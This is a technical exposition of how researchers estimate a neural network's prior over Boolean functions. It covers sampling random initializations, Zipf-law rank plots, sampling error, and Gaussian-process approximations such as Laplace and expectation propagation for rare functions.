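# Sampling random neural network initializations to estimate their prior over Boolean functions

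## The functions that an untrained network computes

Sampling random initializations shows which functions a neural network tends to compute before training. An experimenter chooses the network's architecture, draws its weights at random, records the function it computes, and repeats this millions of times. The frequency of each function estimates its probability under random weights. This distribution over functions is called the network's prior, and researchers study it because it may account for much of what networks do after training. The method only works on functions small enough to write out in full, so the typical experiment uses a network that takes a few bits as input and returns one bit.

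### Networks with random weights

An artificial neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable constants. In the fully connected kind, units stand in layers, and each unit receives the outputs of every unit in the layer before it. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a constant, the weight of that connection, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias term. It then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. In the notation of Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, a network with $L$ hidden layers, weights $w_l$, bias terms $b_l$ and activation function $\sigma$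 works like this:

$$h^{(1)}(x) = w_0 x + b_0, \qquad h^{(l+1)}(x) = w_l\,\sigma(h^{(l)}(x)) + b_l$$

$$f(x) = 1 \text{ if } h^{(L+1)}(x) > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The last line is the threshold, which turns the final number into a yes or a no. (The bias term has nothing to do with the other sense of "bias" in this field, a learner's tendency to favour some functions over others.)

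Before training, every weight and bias term in a network is drawn at random, usually from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero. This step is called random initialization. Training, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then changes these values in small steps that reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The network already computes a function before training, using its initial weights and biases.

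A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is randomly initialized with weights of 0.7 and −1.2 and a bias of 0.3. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the sums are 0.3, −0.9, 1.0 and −0.2, which the threshold turns into 1, 0, 1 and 0. The network happens to compute "not $x_2$". Raising the first weight to 0.8 changes two of the sums but none of the outputs. Raising it to 1.0 makes the last sum positive, so the network computes a different function.

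### Boolean functions and truth tables

A Boolean function is a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits. There are $2^n$ such strings. List them in numerical order, write the output for each, and the result is a string of $2^n$ bits, the truth table, which pins the function down completely. For two bits the truth table has four entries, so there are 16 functions. Here they are, each beside its negation:

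| Truth table (00, 01, 10, 11) | Rule | Negation | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | always 0 | 1111 | always 1 |
| 0001 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1110 | not both |
| 0010 | $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1101 | not $x_1$, or $x_2$ |
| 0011 | $x_1$ | 1100 | not $x_1$ |
| 0100 | $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 1011 | $x_1$, or not $x_2$ |
| 0101 | $x_2$ | 1010 | not $x_2$ |
| 0110 | exactly one of the two | 1001 | both the same |
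| 0111 | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1000 | neither |

There are $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions of $n$ bits, which is 256 for three bits, 65,536 for four, and over four billion for five. For seven bits, the usual size in this literature, the truth table has 128 entries, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

Some networks cannot compute every Boolean function of their inputs. The two-input perceptron can compute 14 of the 16 functions in the table, but not "exactly one of the two" or "both the same". Hidden layers remove this limit if they have enough units. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer's 1991 textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*, describes a construction with one hidden unit for every possible input string, or 128 units for seven bits. Each unit switches on only for its own string, and the output weights determine which strings give a 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues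 proved a smaller bound, under which $l$ hidden layers of $n + 2^{\,n-1-\log_2 l} + 1$ units each are enough. The formula gives 40 units per layer for seven inputs and two hidden layers. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already used this shape in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), and had checked that it could express almost every function of seven bits.

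### From weights to a probability for each function

The network with two hidden layers of 40 units has 2,001 weights and bias terms. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the rule $\mathcal{M}$ that takes each complete setting $\theta$ of these parameters to the function the network then computes the parameter-function map. There is a continuum of settings but only a finite number of functions, so vast numbers of settings must compute the same function. Some of this sharing is trivial, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Nearly every setting has about $10^{95}$ such relabelled copies, but they favour no function because the factor is the same for all of them. The quantity of interest is the size of the whole region of weight space in which the network computes a function $f$, which can differ from one function to the next.

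Call that region $\Theta_f$, and let $q(\theta)$ be the probability density from which the designer draws the weights. The prior probability of $f$ is then

$$P(f) = \int_{\Theta_f} q(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The integral over the region $\Theta_f$ adds up the probability of all the weight settings that compute $f$. When the weights are drawn uniformly from a box, $P(f)$ is the fraction of the box's volume that lies in $\Theta_f$.

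The two-input perceptron is small enough to work out by hand if we drop the bias term and draw both weights independently from the same bell curve around zero. On input 00 the sum is zero, so the output is 0. On 01 the output depends on the sign of $w_2$, on 10 on the sign of $w_1$, and on 11 on the sign of $w_1 + w_2$. Both weights are positive a quarter of the time, and the network computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$". Both are negative another quarter of the time, and it computes "always 0". When the signs differ, the weight with the larger magnitude decides the output on 11, so 0011, 0010, 0101 and 0100 each have probability one eighth. The other ten functions never occur.

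The baseline for comparison is the assumption that every function is equally likely, which Mingard, Skalse and colleagues call the "naive null-model". For functions of $n$ bits, it gives $P(f) = 2^{-2^n}$, which is 1/16 for two bits and about $3 \times 10^{-39}$ for seven. The toy perceptron already departs from this baseline, though partly because it cannot express most functions. For a seven-bit network that can express them all, the null model implies a chance of about $10^{-19}$ that any function appears twice in ten billion random draws, but repeats are very common in real samples.

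The null model also describes a learner that cannot generalize. Suppose the training examples fix the outputs on 64 of the 128 inputs. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions still fit, and exactly half of them give a 1 on any given input outside the training set. A learner that picks one of these functions at random is therefore guessing on unseen inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) plotted this learner next to trained networks in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, and it did no better than chance on those inputs.

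### Why the prior might predict generalization

Real networks do much better than chance on many tasks, so something must make them prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others. One candidate is the prior. Suppose training ends at each function that fits the training set $S$ with a probability proportional to $P(f)$. Then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

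where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. A very patient person could produce this distribution without any training: draw random weights, test the network on $S$, throw it away if it makes a mistake, and start again. Some theorists now study versions of that procedure as learning algorithms in their own right. *Neural networks can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer* is the subtitle of *Deep lifts* (2026), which deals with networks drawn uniformly from those that fit the data.

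In the toy perceptron, suppose the only training example is that input 10 should give 1. Three of the perceptron's functions fit this example: "$x_1$ or $x_2$", with prior probability 1/4, and 0011 and 0010, with 1/8 each. Dividing by their total of 1/2 gives posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first two functions output 1 on input 11, so the network outputs 1 there with probability 3/4. With a flat prior over all 16 functions, that probability would be 1/2. The example contains no information about input 11, so the preference for 1 comes entirely from the prior.

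Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed informally that "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." This is a hypothesis, and the definition of $P(f)$ does not guarantee it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) made this assumption its main question. It compared $P(f)$, which measures the volume of weights that already compute $f$, with the volume of starting weights from which training ends at $f$, and reported a close correlation on several standard datasets. If the two volumes differed greatly, the training algorithm itself would be an important source of the network's bias toward certain functions, and sampling untrained networks would be much less informative about trained ones.

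Even if the hypothesis holds, a biased prior is useful only when it favors the right functions. Averaged over every possible target function, all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs, a "no free lunch" theorem that Mingard, Rees and colleagues mention in their own discussion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) more sharply criticizes the claim that networks generalize because good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones. It argues that this claim is either circular or ill-defined as a basic explanation, because which solutions count as good depends on the target and the test data as well as on the training set. A bias towards simple functions is on firmer ground, because it is a property of the network and its initialization that one can measure without specifying a target. The philosophical paper *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reaches a compatible view that a prior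 is an assumption with no justification, which is a good reason to find out exactly what the assumption is.

### Early measurements

People were measuring these volumes long before 2018. Denker, Schwartz and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a way to measure the information content of a learning task in *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization* (1987). They also observed that a network with more resources than it needs does not find the symmetric, local solutions that people seem to prefer.

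Denker and Wittner (1988) described what they called the ensemble viewpoint in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*. They considered a huge number of replicas of one network, each with different, fixed weights. Learning then consists of discarding the replicas that disagree with the examples. Replicas that compute the same Boolean function go in the same bin. Each example eliminates at most about half of the bins, so if all $2^{2^N}$ bins for $N$ input bits are occupied, narrowing them to one takes all $2^N$ possible examples. Denker and Wittner concluded that a completely general network cannot generalize.

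That simplified argument counts bins and ignores how many replicas sit in each. If the bins are very unequal, a few examples can leave almost all the surviving replicas in a handful of bins, while astronomically many nearly empty ones remain. A network could then be able to express everything and still generalize well, provided $P(f)$ is uneven enough. A count weighted by volume was available soon afterwards. Hertz and colleagues define the volume $V_0(f)$ of the region that implements $f$, divide by the total volume $V_0$, and describe the ratio $R_0(f)$ as the probability of getting $f$ from random weights. It is the same quantity as $P(f)$. From it they compute an entropy,

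$$S_0 = -\sum_f R_0(f)\log_2 R_0(f)$$

which measures in bits how diverse the functions of an architecture effectively are. The toy perceptron scores 2.5 bits, against 4 for the null model on two inputs and 128 on seven.

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, drew a striking consequence. Take a function that agrees with the target on a fraction $g$ of inputs. It survives $p$ random training examples with probability $g^p$. So if $\rho_0(g)$ describes how weight space divides among the values of $g$ before learning, the distribution after $p$ examples is roughly proportional to $g^p \rho_0(g)$, and the expected success rate is

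$$G(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 g^{\,p+1}\rho_0(g)\,dg}{\int_0^1 g^{\,p}\rho_0(g)\,dg}$$

The whole average learning curve follows from a distribution that exists before training starts. This was tested by exhaustively enumerating small networks on the task of recognizing whether an input of 9 to 11 bits contained two or more separate runs of ones. The predicted curve had the right shape, but numerical errors made its exact values inaccurate.

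The average is over all the weights that fit the data, but a training run follows a path through weight space, and the learning rule may favour some regions over others. This limitation, noted in the textbook account of this work, still applies.

*Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), also from Bell Labs, explored all the possible connection strengths of an architecture to find the resulting distribution over input-output mappings. *On the Complexity of Neural-Network-Learned Functions* cites a 1990 paper by Gordon and Peretto on the distribution of Boolean gates in two-input networks. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) traces the idea of a prior over functions to separate work on Bayesian and infinitely wide neural networks.

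By 2018, networks with far more weights than training examples were generalizing well, contrary to the standard view, taught by Hertz and colleagues, that too many weights make a network generalize poorly. Valle Pérez and colleagues started from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that networks could memorize random labels for images without much extra training. A network that flexible could fit its training data with many functions that generalize poorly, so a limit on what it can express does not explain why it avoids them. Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed that the main explanation is the parameter-function map, which gives a small set of simple functions a large share of the prior probability. To test this, they returned to Boolean functions, where they could draw weights at random and count how often each function appeared.

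## Drawing random weights and counting functions

The experiment fits in a dozen lines of pseudocode. This version uses the network of Valle Pérez and colleagues, with 7 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units.

```
n = 7
N = 10^8                                   (number of draws)
X = all 2^n input strings in numerical order, one per row
count = empty table

repeat N times:
    draw W0, b0, W1, b1, W2, b2 at random  (2,001 numbers)
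    H = relu(X W0 + b0)                    (128 rows, 40 columns)
    H = relu(H W1 + b1)
    y = H W2 + b2                          (128 numbers)
    f = the 128 bits "y > 0", in order
    count[f] = count[f] + 1

estimate of P(f) = count[f] / N
```

The matrix `X` contains every input the network can receive, so a single pass returns the truth table. One draw takes about 250,000 multiplications, so $10^8$ draws take about $2.5 \times 10^{13}$, a small job for one graphics processor. The 128 output bits fit in 16 bytes, which the program uses as the key for each function's count. Valle Pérez and colleagues took between $10^6$ and $10^{10}$ draws, depending on the plot. Mingard, Rees and colleagues took $10^8$ per network in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, published in a journal in January 2025.

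Two symmetries can be used to test the code. Reversing the sign of every parameter in the last layer turns $f$ into its negation, and a distribution symmetric about zero gives both settings the same density, so $f$ and its negation must have equal probability. Swapping two input bits only swaps two columns of weights, so reordering the bits cannot change a function's probability either. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues sampled a seven-bit perceptron without a bias term, and the seven most frequent functions with exactly 64 ones were 0101… and its reorderings, each of which copies one input bit.

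### The number of inputs and the width

The choice of $n$ is a compromise between sampling rare functions and measuring simplicity. With four bits, $10^8$ draws reach even quite rare functions, but the truth table has only 16 entries. The usual measure of a function's simplicity, how well its truth table compresses, works badly on such short strings, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues noted when they ran four-bit and five-bit networks. With seven bits, the truth table has 128 entries and the common functions still appear often enough to count, but most of the others never appear.

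A function missing from the count may be rare, or the network may be too narrow to express it. Using a network wide enough to express every Boolean function rules out the second explanation. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that one hidden layer of $2^{n-1}$ ReLU units is enough for $n$ input bits. For seven bits, that is 64 units, half the 128 used in the textbook construction.

The proof constructs a network for any Boolean function. Each input on which the function gives 1 is assigned its own hidden unit, with weight +1 from every bit that is 1 in that input, weight −1 from every bit that is 0, and a bias of 1 minus the number of ones. The unit's sum is then 1 minus the number of bits in which the actual input differs from the assigned one, so after the ReLU the unit gives 1 on an exact match and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds these values, and its total is positive exactly when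 the function gives 1. If the function gives 1 on more than 64 inputs, the proof builds the network for its negation instead, reverses the sign of the output weights and sets the output bias to 0.5.

The other lemma spreads the same matching units over several layers. Each layer also needs $n$ units that pass the input along unchanged and one unit that records whether any match has occurred so far. With two layers and seven bits, this gives a width of 7 + 32 + 1 = 40. Nobody has shown that either bound is tight, so smaller networks may also be fully expressive. Both lemmas show only that suitable weights exist, and an expressible function can still be so improbable that no one will ever draw it.

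### Weights, bias terms and input coding

When weights are drawn uniformly from a box, $P(f)$ is the fraction of the box's volume in which the network computes $f$. Gaussian weights match the theory of very wide networks, which researchers use to estimate the probabilities of rarer functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried both distributions at several variances, and the spread of probabilities hardly changed.

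The probabilities of individual functions are more sensitive to the weight distribution. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues calculated the probability that a bias-free perceptron computes the function 0101…01, which copies the last input bit. This happens when the last weight is positive, all the others are negative, and the last one outweighs the rest combined. For weights uniform between −1 and 1, all $n$ weights have the required signs with probability $1/2^n$. Given these signs, the last weight outweighs the others combined with probability $1/n!$, so the function has probability $1/(2^n\,n!)$, or 1/3,840 for five bits. With Gaussian weights, the function was roughly three times as common. Yet on seven bits, plots of the sorted probabilities looked almost the same for the two distributions, so similar curves do not mean that each function has the same rank under both.

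The scale of the weights matters less than one might expect. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number $c$ leaves its function unchanged. The reason is that $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ when $\sigma$ is the ReLU and $c > 0$. The first layer's sums become $c\,h^{(1)}$. The next layer's become

$$(c\,w_1)\,\sigma(c\,h^{(1)}) = c^2\, w_1 \sigma(h^{(1)}) = c^2 h^{(2)}$$

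and so on up to the output, which becomes $c^{L+1} h^{(L+1)}$ for $L$ hidden layers. The threshold keeps only the sign, and multiplying by a positive number does not change the sign. So a standard deviation of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 give exactly the same $P(f)$, and a Gaussian draw amounts to picking a random direction in weight space.

Bias terms break this symmetry. If $c$ also multiplies the bias terms, the second layer's sums become $c^2 w_1\sigma(h^{(1)}) + c\,b_1$, and the bias term shrinks relative to the rest as $c$ grows. In practice the effect seems to be small for ReLU networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the weights' standard deviation, keeping the bias terms' standard deviation at a tenth of that value, and the spread of $P(f)$ barely changed. Other activation functions, such as tanh, lack the scaling property, and for them the variance matters a great deal.

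Bias terms let a network express more functions. With inputs coded as 0 and 1, the all-zeros input makes every sum in a bias-free network zero, so the output on that input is always 0 and the network cannot express half of all Boolean functions. Bias terms should still be moderate, because large ones swamp the weights. A perceptron with a very large bias term returns the same output on every input, and Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that the probability of the function that always returns 0 rises towards one half as the spread of the bias term increases.

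The inputs can also be coded as −1 and +1, which puts them all at the same distance from the origin. If the network has bias terms, this coding doesn't let it express any new functions. Writing $x = (s+1)/2$ for a bit coded as $s = \pm 1$, the first layer's sum $w \cdot x + b$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2} w \cdot s + (b + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i)$, so rescaling the weights and shifting the bias converts one coding into the other. The probabilities of the functions do change, because under the 0/1 coding the effective bias depends on the weights. The difference is extreme for a perceptron without a bias term, which behaves oddly on −1/+1 inputs, but it shrinks quickly as layers are added.

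### Sampling error

Each draw either produces $f$ or does not, so the count for $f$ follows a binomial distribution with mean $NP$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$. For small $P$ the relative error of the estimate is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{NP(1-P)}}{NP} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}}$$

In a sample of $10^8$ draws, a function with probability $10^{-4}$ appears about 10,000 times, so the relative standard error of its estimated probability is 1%. At $10^{-6}$ the error is 10%, and at $10^{-8}$ it is as large as the probability itself. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

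Reordering the input bits of a seven-bit function gives up to 5,040 different functions, and negating the output doubles that. All of these have the same probability, so pooling their counts can have the effect of up to 10,080 times as many draws. Highly symmetric functions gain least, but they tend to be the common ones, which are easiest to estimate without pooling.

If a function never appears in $N$ draws, its probability $P$ is below about $3/N$ at 95% confidence, because the chance of missing it is $(1-P)^N \approx e^{-NP}$, which falls below 5% once $NP$ exceeds 3. For example, Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew $10^8$ samples from a ten-layer tanh network with five input bits and never found the truth table 1001 repeated eight times, which is the very simple rule "the last two bits are the same". They recorded its probability as below $10^{-8}$. That is slightly too strong, since a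 function with a probability of exactly $10^{-8}$ would be missed in 37% of samples of this size. The 95% limit is $3 \times 10^{-8}$.

Even that limit is over a hundred times the average probability of a five-bit function, which is $2^{-32}$ or about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. The missing function might still be more probable than average, so the sample cannot show that the network is biased against it. With four bits, sampling can reveal such a bias, because the average function should appear about 1,500 times in $10^8$ draws. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found four-bit functions that appeared far less often.

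A function that appears exactly once in $N$ draws has an estimated probability of $1/N$, the smallest nonzero estimate possible, but its true probability is usually much lower. Suppose that a function has probability $10^{-10}$. It has a 1% chance of appearing in $10^8$ draws, and if it does, its estimate is a hundred times too high. There are so many such functions that the sample always includes some. Valle Pérez and colleagues demonstrated the effect by plotting samples of $10^6$, $10^7$ and $10^8$ draws from the same network. Each sample had a floor of points at $1/N$, including many functions whose probabilities were overestimated, and the floor dropped as the sample grew.

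For this reason most published plots leave out functions that appeared only once, and some also leave out those that appeared twice. Mingard, Rees and colleagues kept the single appearances for two of the tanh networks with large initial weights, because no function appeared twice in $10^8$ draws. Leaving out single appearances is wrong when adding up the probability of a class of functions. The estimate for each function is poor, but the total is unbiased, and functions that appeared once probably account for most of the draws in a seven-bit experiment.

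### The rank plot and Zipf's law

To see the distribution as a whole, sort the functions by frequency, so that the most common has rank 1, and plot frequency against rank with both axes logarithmic. For the seven-bit network the points fall close to a straight line with slope −1. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf, who found it in the frequencies of words. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted

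$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln N_O}, \qquad N_O = 2^{128}$$

where $r$ is the rank and $N_O$ the number of functions. The formula has no adjustable constant. The sum of $1/r$ over all ranks up to $N_O$ is close to $\ln N_O$, so the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 fixes the height of the line. Since $\ln 2^{128} \approx 88.7$, the most common function should have a probability of about 1.1%, and the millionth about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that the same formula also describes a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, at least at the larger ranks.

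If the law holds at every rank, only the $N/88.7$ most probable functions have a probability of at least $1/N$, so only these have an expected count of at least one in $N$ draws.

| Draws | Functions with $P \ge 1/N$ | Their share of all the probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 11,000 | 11% |
| $10^7$ | 113,000 | 14% |
| $10^8$ | 1.1 million | 16% |
| $10^{10}$ | 113 million | 22% |

A sample of $10^8$ draws resolves about a million functions out of $3 \times 10^{38}$, and those million account for about 16% of the probability. Each tenfold increase in the sample adds less than three percentage points. Reaching half the probability would take about $10^{21}$ draws, so other studies calculate small probabilities from a Gaussian-process approximation or, like *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, replace independent draws with a random walk biased toward rare regions of weight space. With eight-bit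 inputs, $\ln N_O$ doubles and the share that $10^8$ draws resolve falls to about 8%.

Most of the remaining 84% of draws hit functions that appear only once. Under the law, the number of functions that appear exactly $k$ times is about

$$\frac{N}{88.7}\cdot\frac{1}{k(k-1)} \quad \text{for } k \ge 2$$

and about 84 million functions appear once. The average true probability of these 84 million is only about 1/74 of their estimate. Functions that appear twice are still too high by a factor of two on average, and those that appear ten times by about 11%. This part of the law is easy to test, because the share of draws that produced a one-time function is itself a good estimate of the total probability of all the functions not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published this result in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

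Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated from the fit that $P(f)$ ranges over 39 orders of magnitude, from about $10^{-2}$ at rank 1 to about $3 \times 10^{-41}$ at the last rank. Their largest sample, $10^{10}$ draws, covers probabilities down to about $10^{-10}$, so they measured about 8 of the 39 orders and extrapolated the other 30 or so.

The size of the range is still fairly safe because it doesn't depend on Zipf's law. The probabilities of the $2^{128}$ functions must add up to 1, so their average is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, and at least one function must be at or below that average. If one function has a probability of 1%, the range is therefore at least 36 orders of magnitude, whatever the shape of the curve. The extrapolation provides that shape, and therefore the number of functions at each probability.

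The evidence is weaker there. The line's height matches the data well, but the match is less impressive than it looks because the height depends only on the logarithm of $N_O$. If Zipf's law stopped at rank $10^{30}$ and all later functions had negligible probability, the line would rise by only 28%, which is hard to notice on an axis that spans eight orders of magnitude.

A better test is to predict the number of functions in a system where it is known. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues did this for a seven-bit perceptron with a bias term, which can compute about 8.4 billion functions. The slope of its rank plot was −0.85 rather than −1, and extending the fitted line until the probabilities added up to 1 gave 7.63 billion functions, 91% of the true number. This is encouraging, but the estimate is sensitive to the slope. With the intercept fixed, a slope of −0.84 would cut the estimate by more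 than half. The extrapolation also covered only a few orders of magnitude, compared with thirty for the deeper network.

In smaller systems the tail does not follow Zipf's law exactly. A five-bit perceptron without a bias term has few enough functions to sample them all, and its probabilities depart from the law at the highest ranks. For seven bits, Mingard, Rees and colleagues made a rough estimate that does not assume the law. They grouped functions by complexity and divided each group's total probability by its number of functions. This gave a range of about 38 orders of magnitude for a tanh network with ordinary weights. But the method gives only an average for each group, and where a group was too rare to sample, they had to extrapolate its size or probability from a fitted line.

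## Estimating probabilities too small to count

When a function appears too rarely in random samples to estimate its probability by counting, researchers have to calculate it. On any fixed set of inputs, the outputs of a very wide random network follow a joint normal distribution, so the probability of a function is the probability that a normal vector has a particular pattern of signs. No formula gives that probability for 128 inputs, so researchers approximate it numerically.

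### Why a wide network's outputs are normal

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units, and draw the output weights $w_j$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Its output on input $x$ is

$$h^{(2)}(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\sigma(h^{(1)}_j(x))$$

The hidden units add independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a normal distribution as $N$ grows. Across all 128 inputs, each unit adds a vector of 128 numbers, and by the same argument the sum of these vectors approaches a joint normal distribution. Dividing the weight variance by $N$ keeps the sum from growing with the width. Radford Neal published this result in 1994.

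With more hidden layers, the terms are no longer independent, because all the units in a layer take input from the same units in the previous layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoided this by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives exactly normal inputs. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the harder result that the limit also holds when all the layers widen together. Their proof covers any continuous activation function that grows at most linearly, including ReLU and tanh.

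A joint normal distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances. The function that gives the covariance between the outputs on two inputs is the kernel, and one can compute it layer by layer. Let $K_l(x,x')$ be the covariance between a unit's sums $h^{(l)}(x)$ and $h^{(l)}(x')$, and let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the bias terms. For $n$ input bits,

$$K_1(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{n}$$

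$$K_{l+1}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big]$$

where $u$ and $v$ are normal variables with the variances and covariance that $K_l$ gives for $x$ and $x'$. A network with $L$ hidden layers has output covariance $K_{L+1}$. For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, the arc-cosine kernel, which Cho and Saul derived in 2009:

$$K_{l+1}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{K_l(x,x)\,K_l(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta_l + (\pi-\theta_l)\cos\theta_l\big)$$

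$$\theta_l = \arccos\frac{K_l(x,x')}{\sqrt{K_l(x,x)\,K_l(x',x')}}$$

Suppose the network has seven inputs coded as −1 and +1, no bias terms and two hidden layers. Two inputs that differ in one bit start with a correlation of 5/7, or 0.714. The formula raises it to 0.761 after one hidden layer and 0.796 after two. Two inputs that differ in every bit start at −1, and go to 0 and then to 0.318. Every pair of inputs therefore ends up positively correlated, so the network tends to give them the same answer. (Repeating the recursion many times shows what depth does to the prior, a later topic.)

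### The probability of a sign pattern

Write $y_i$ for the output on the $i$-th input, and let $s_i$ be +1 if the truth table of $f$ has a 1 in that place and −1 if it has a 0. In the limit of infinite width,

$$P(f) = \Pr\big(s_1y_1>0,\;\ldots,\;s_{128}\,y_{128}>0\big), \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, K)$$

The conditions define one orthant, the 128-dimensional version of a quadrant. There are $2^{128}$ orthants, one for each function. If the outputs were independent, every orthant would have probability $2^{-128}$ and the null model would be right. Some functions are more probable than others only because the outputs are correlated.

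For two inputs with correlation $c$, we can write $y_1 = u\cdot g$ and $y_2 = v\cdot g$, where $g$ is a pair of independent standard normal numbers and $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors in the plane at an angle $\theta = \arccos c$ to each other. The signs of $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend only on the direction of $g$, and all directions are equally likely. The lines perpendicular to $u$ and $v$ cut the plane into four wedges. The signs differ in two of them, each of angle $\theta$, so

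$$\Pr(\text{signs differ}) = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos c}{\pi}$$

In the example above, two inputs get different outputs 21% of the time if they differ in one bit and 40% of the time if they differ in every bit.

The probabilities of the eight labellings of three inputs can still be computed exactly. If all three pairs have correlation 0.9, any two outputs differ with probability $\arccos(0.9)/\pi = 0.1436$. Six of the labellings are mixed, with one output differing from the other two, and by symmetry these six are equally likely. Four of them give the first two inputs different outputs, so each mixed labelling has probability $0.1436/4$, or about 0.036. The two constant labellings, 000 and 111, split the remaining probability equally, at about 0.392 each. If the outputs were independent, each of the eight labellings would have probability 0.125.

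This method fails at four inputs because there are eight unknown probabilities, one for each labelling up to negation, but only seven equations. Six come from the pairs of inputs, and one comes from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. For 128 inputs there are $2^{127}$ unknowns and 8,129 equations.

One special case does have an exact solution at any size, and it shows how far moderate correlations can spread the probabilities. Let every pair of outputs have correlation 1/2. Then we can write $y_i = (g_0 + g_i)/\sqrt2$ with independent standard normal $g$'s. Once $g_0$ is fixed, the outputs are independent, and each is positive with probability $u = \Phi(g_0)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over random $g_0$, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so a function with $k$ ones has probability

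$$\int_0^1 u^k(1-u)^{128-k}\,du = \frac{1}{129\binom{128}{k}}$$

The function that always returns 1 has probability 1/129, or 0.8%, and any particular function with 64 ones has probability about $3\times10^{-40}$. These probabilities differ by 37 orders of magnitude, even though under uniform correlations they depend only on a function's number of ones. A real kernel makes similar inputs more correlated than dissimilar ones, so it can give different probabilities to functions with the same number of ones.

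### The Laplace and expectation-propagation approximations

Both approximations replace the normal density, cut off at the walls of the orthant, with an ordinary normal density whose total mass is easy to calculate. Laplace's method places it at the peak of the true density. With a hard threshold this is useless, because in every orthant the density is highest at the corner, the origin, whatever the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore replaced the threshold with a smooth curve, the probit likelihood $\Phi(s_i y_i)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $s_i y_i$ goes from very negative to very positive. The calculation then has three steps:

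1. Find the point $\hat y$ at which $\sum_i \ln\Phi(s_iy_i) - \tfrac12 y^TK^{-1}y$ is largest. The expression has a single peak, and Newton's method finds it quickly.
2. Measure how sharply each term $\ln\Phi(s_iy_i)$ curves downward at $\hat y$, and put these curvatures on the diagonal of a matrix $W$.
3. Integrate the normal density with that peak and curvature:

$$\ln P(f) \approx \sum_i \ln\Phi(s_i\hat y_i) - \tfrac12\,\hat y^TK^{-1}\hat y - \tfrac12\ln\det(I + KW)$$

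For one input with variance 1, the peak is at 0.506 and the estimate is 0.496, compared with an exact probability of 0.5. The method gets worse as the dimension grows, because most of the density's mass in an orthant lies farther from the corner than its peak does.

Expectation propagation (EP) matches averages instead of the peak. Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, describe its use for exactly this kind of integral. It represents each of the 128 conditions by its own scaled normal curve, flat to begin with, and improves the curves one at a time:

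1. Remove the curve for input $i$ from the current approximation.
2. Multiply what remains by the true condition, $s_iy_i>0$ or its probit version, and calculate the mass, mean and variance of the result. Only one dimension matters here, so there are exact formulas.
3. Choose the new curve for input $i$ that reproduces these three numbers.
4. Go on to the next input, and keep cycling until the curves stop changing. The total mass is the estimate of $P(f)$.

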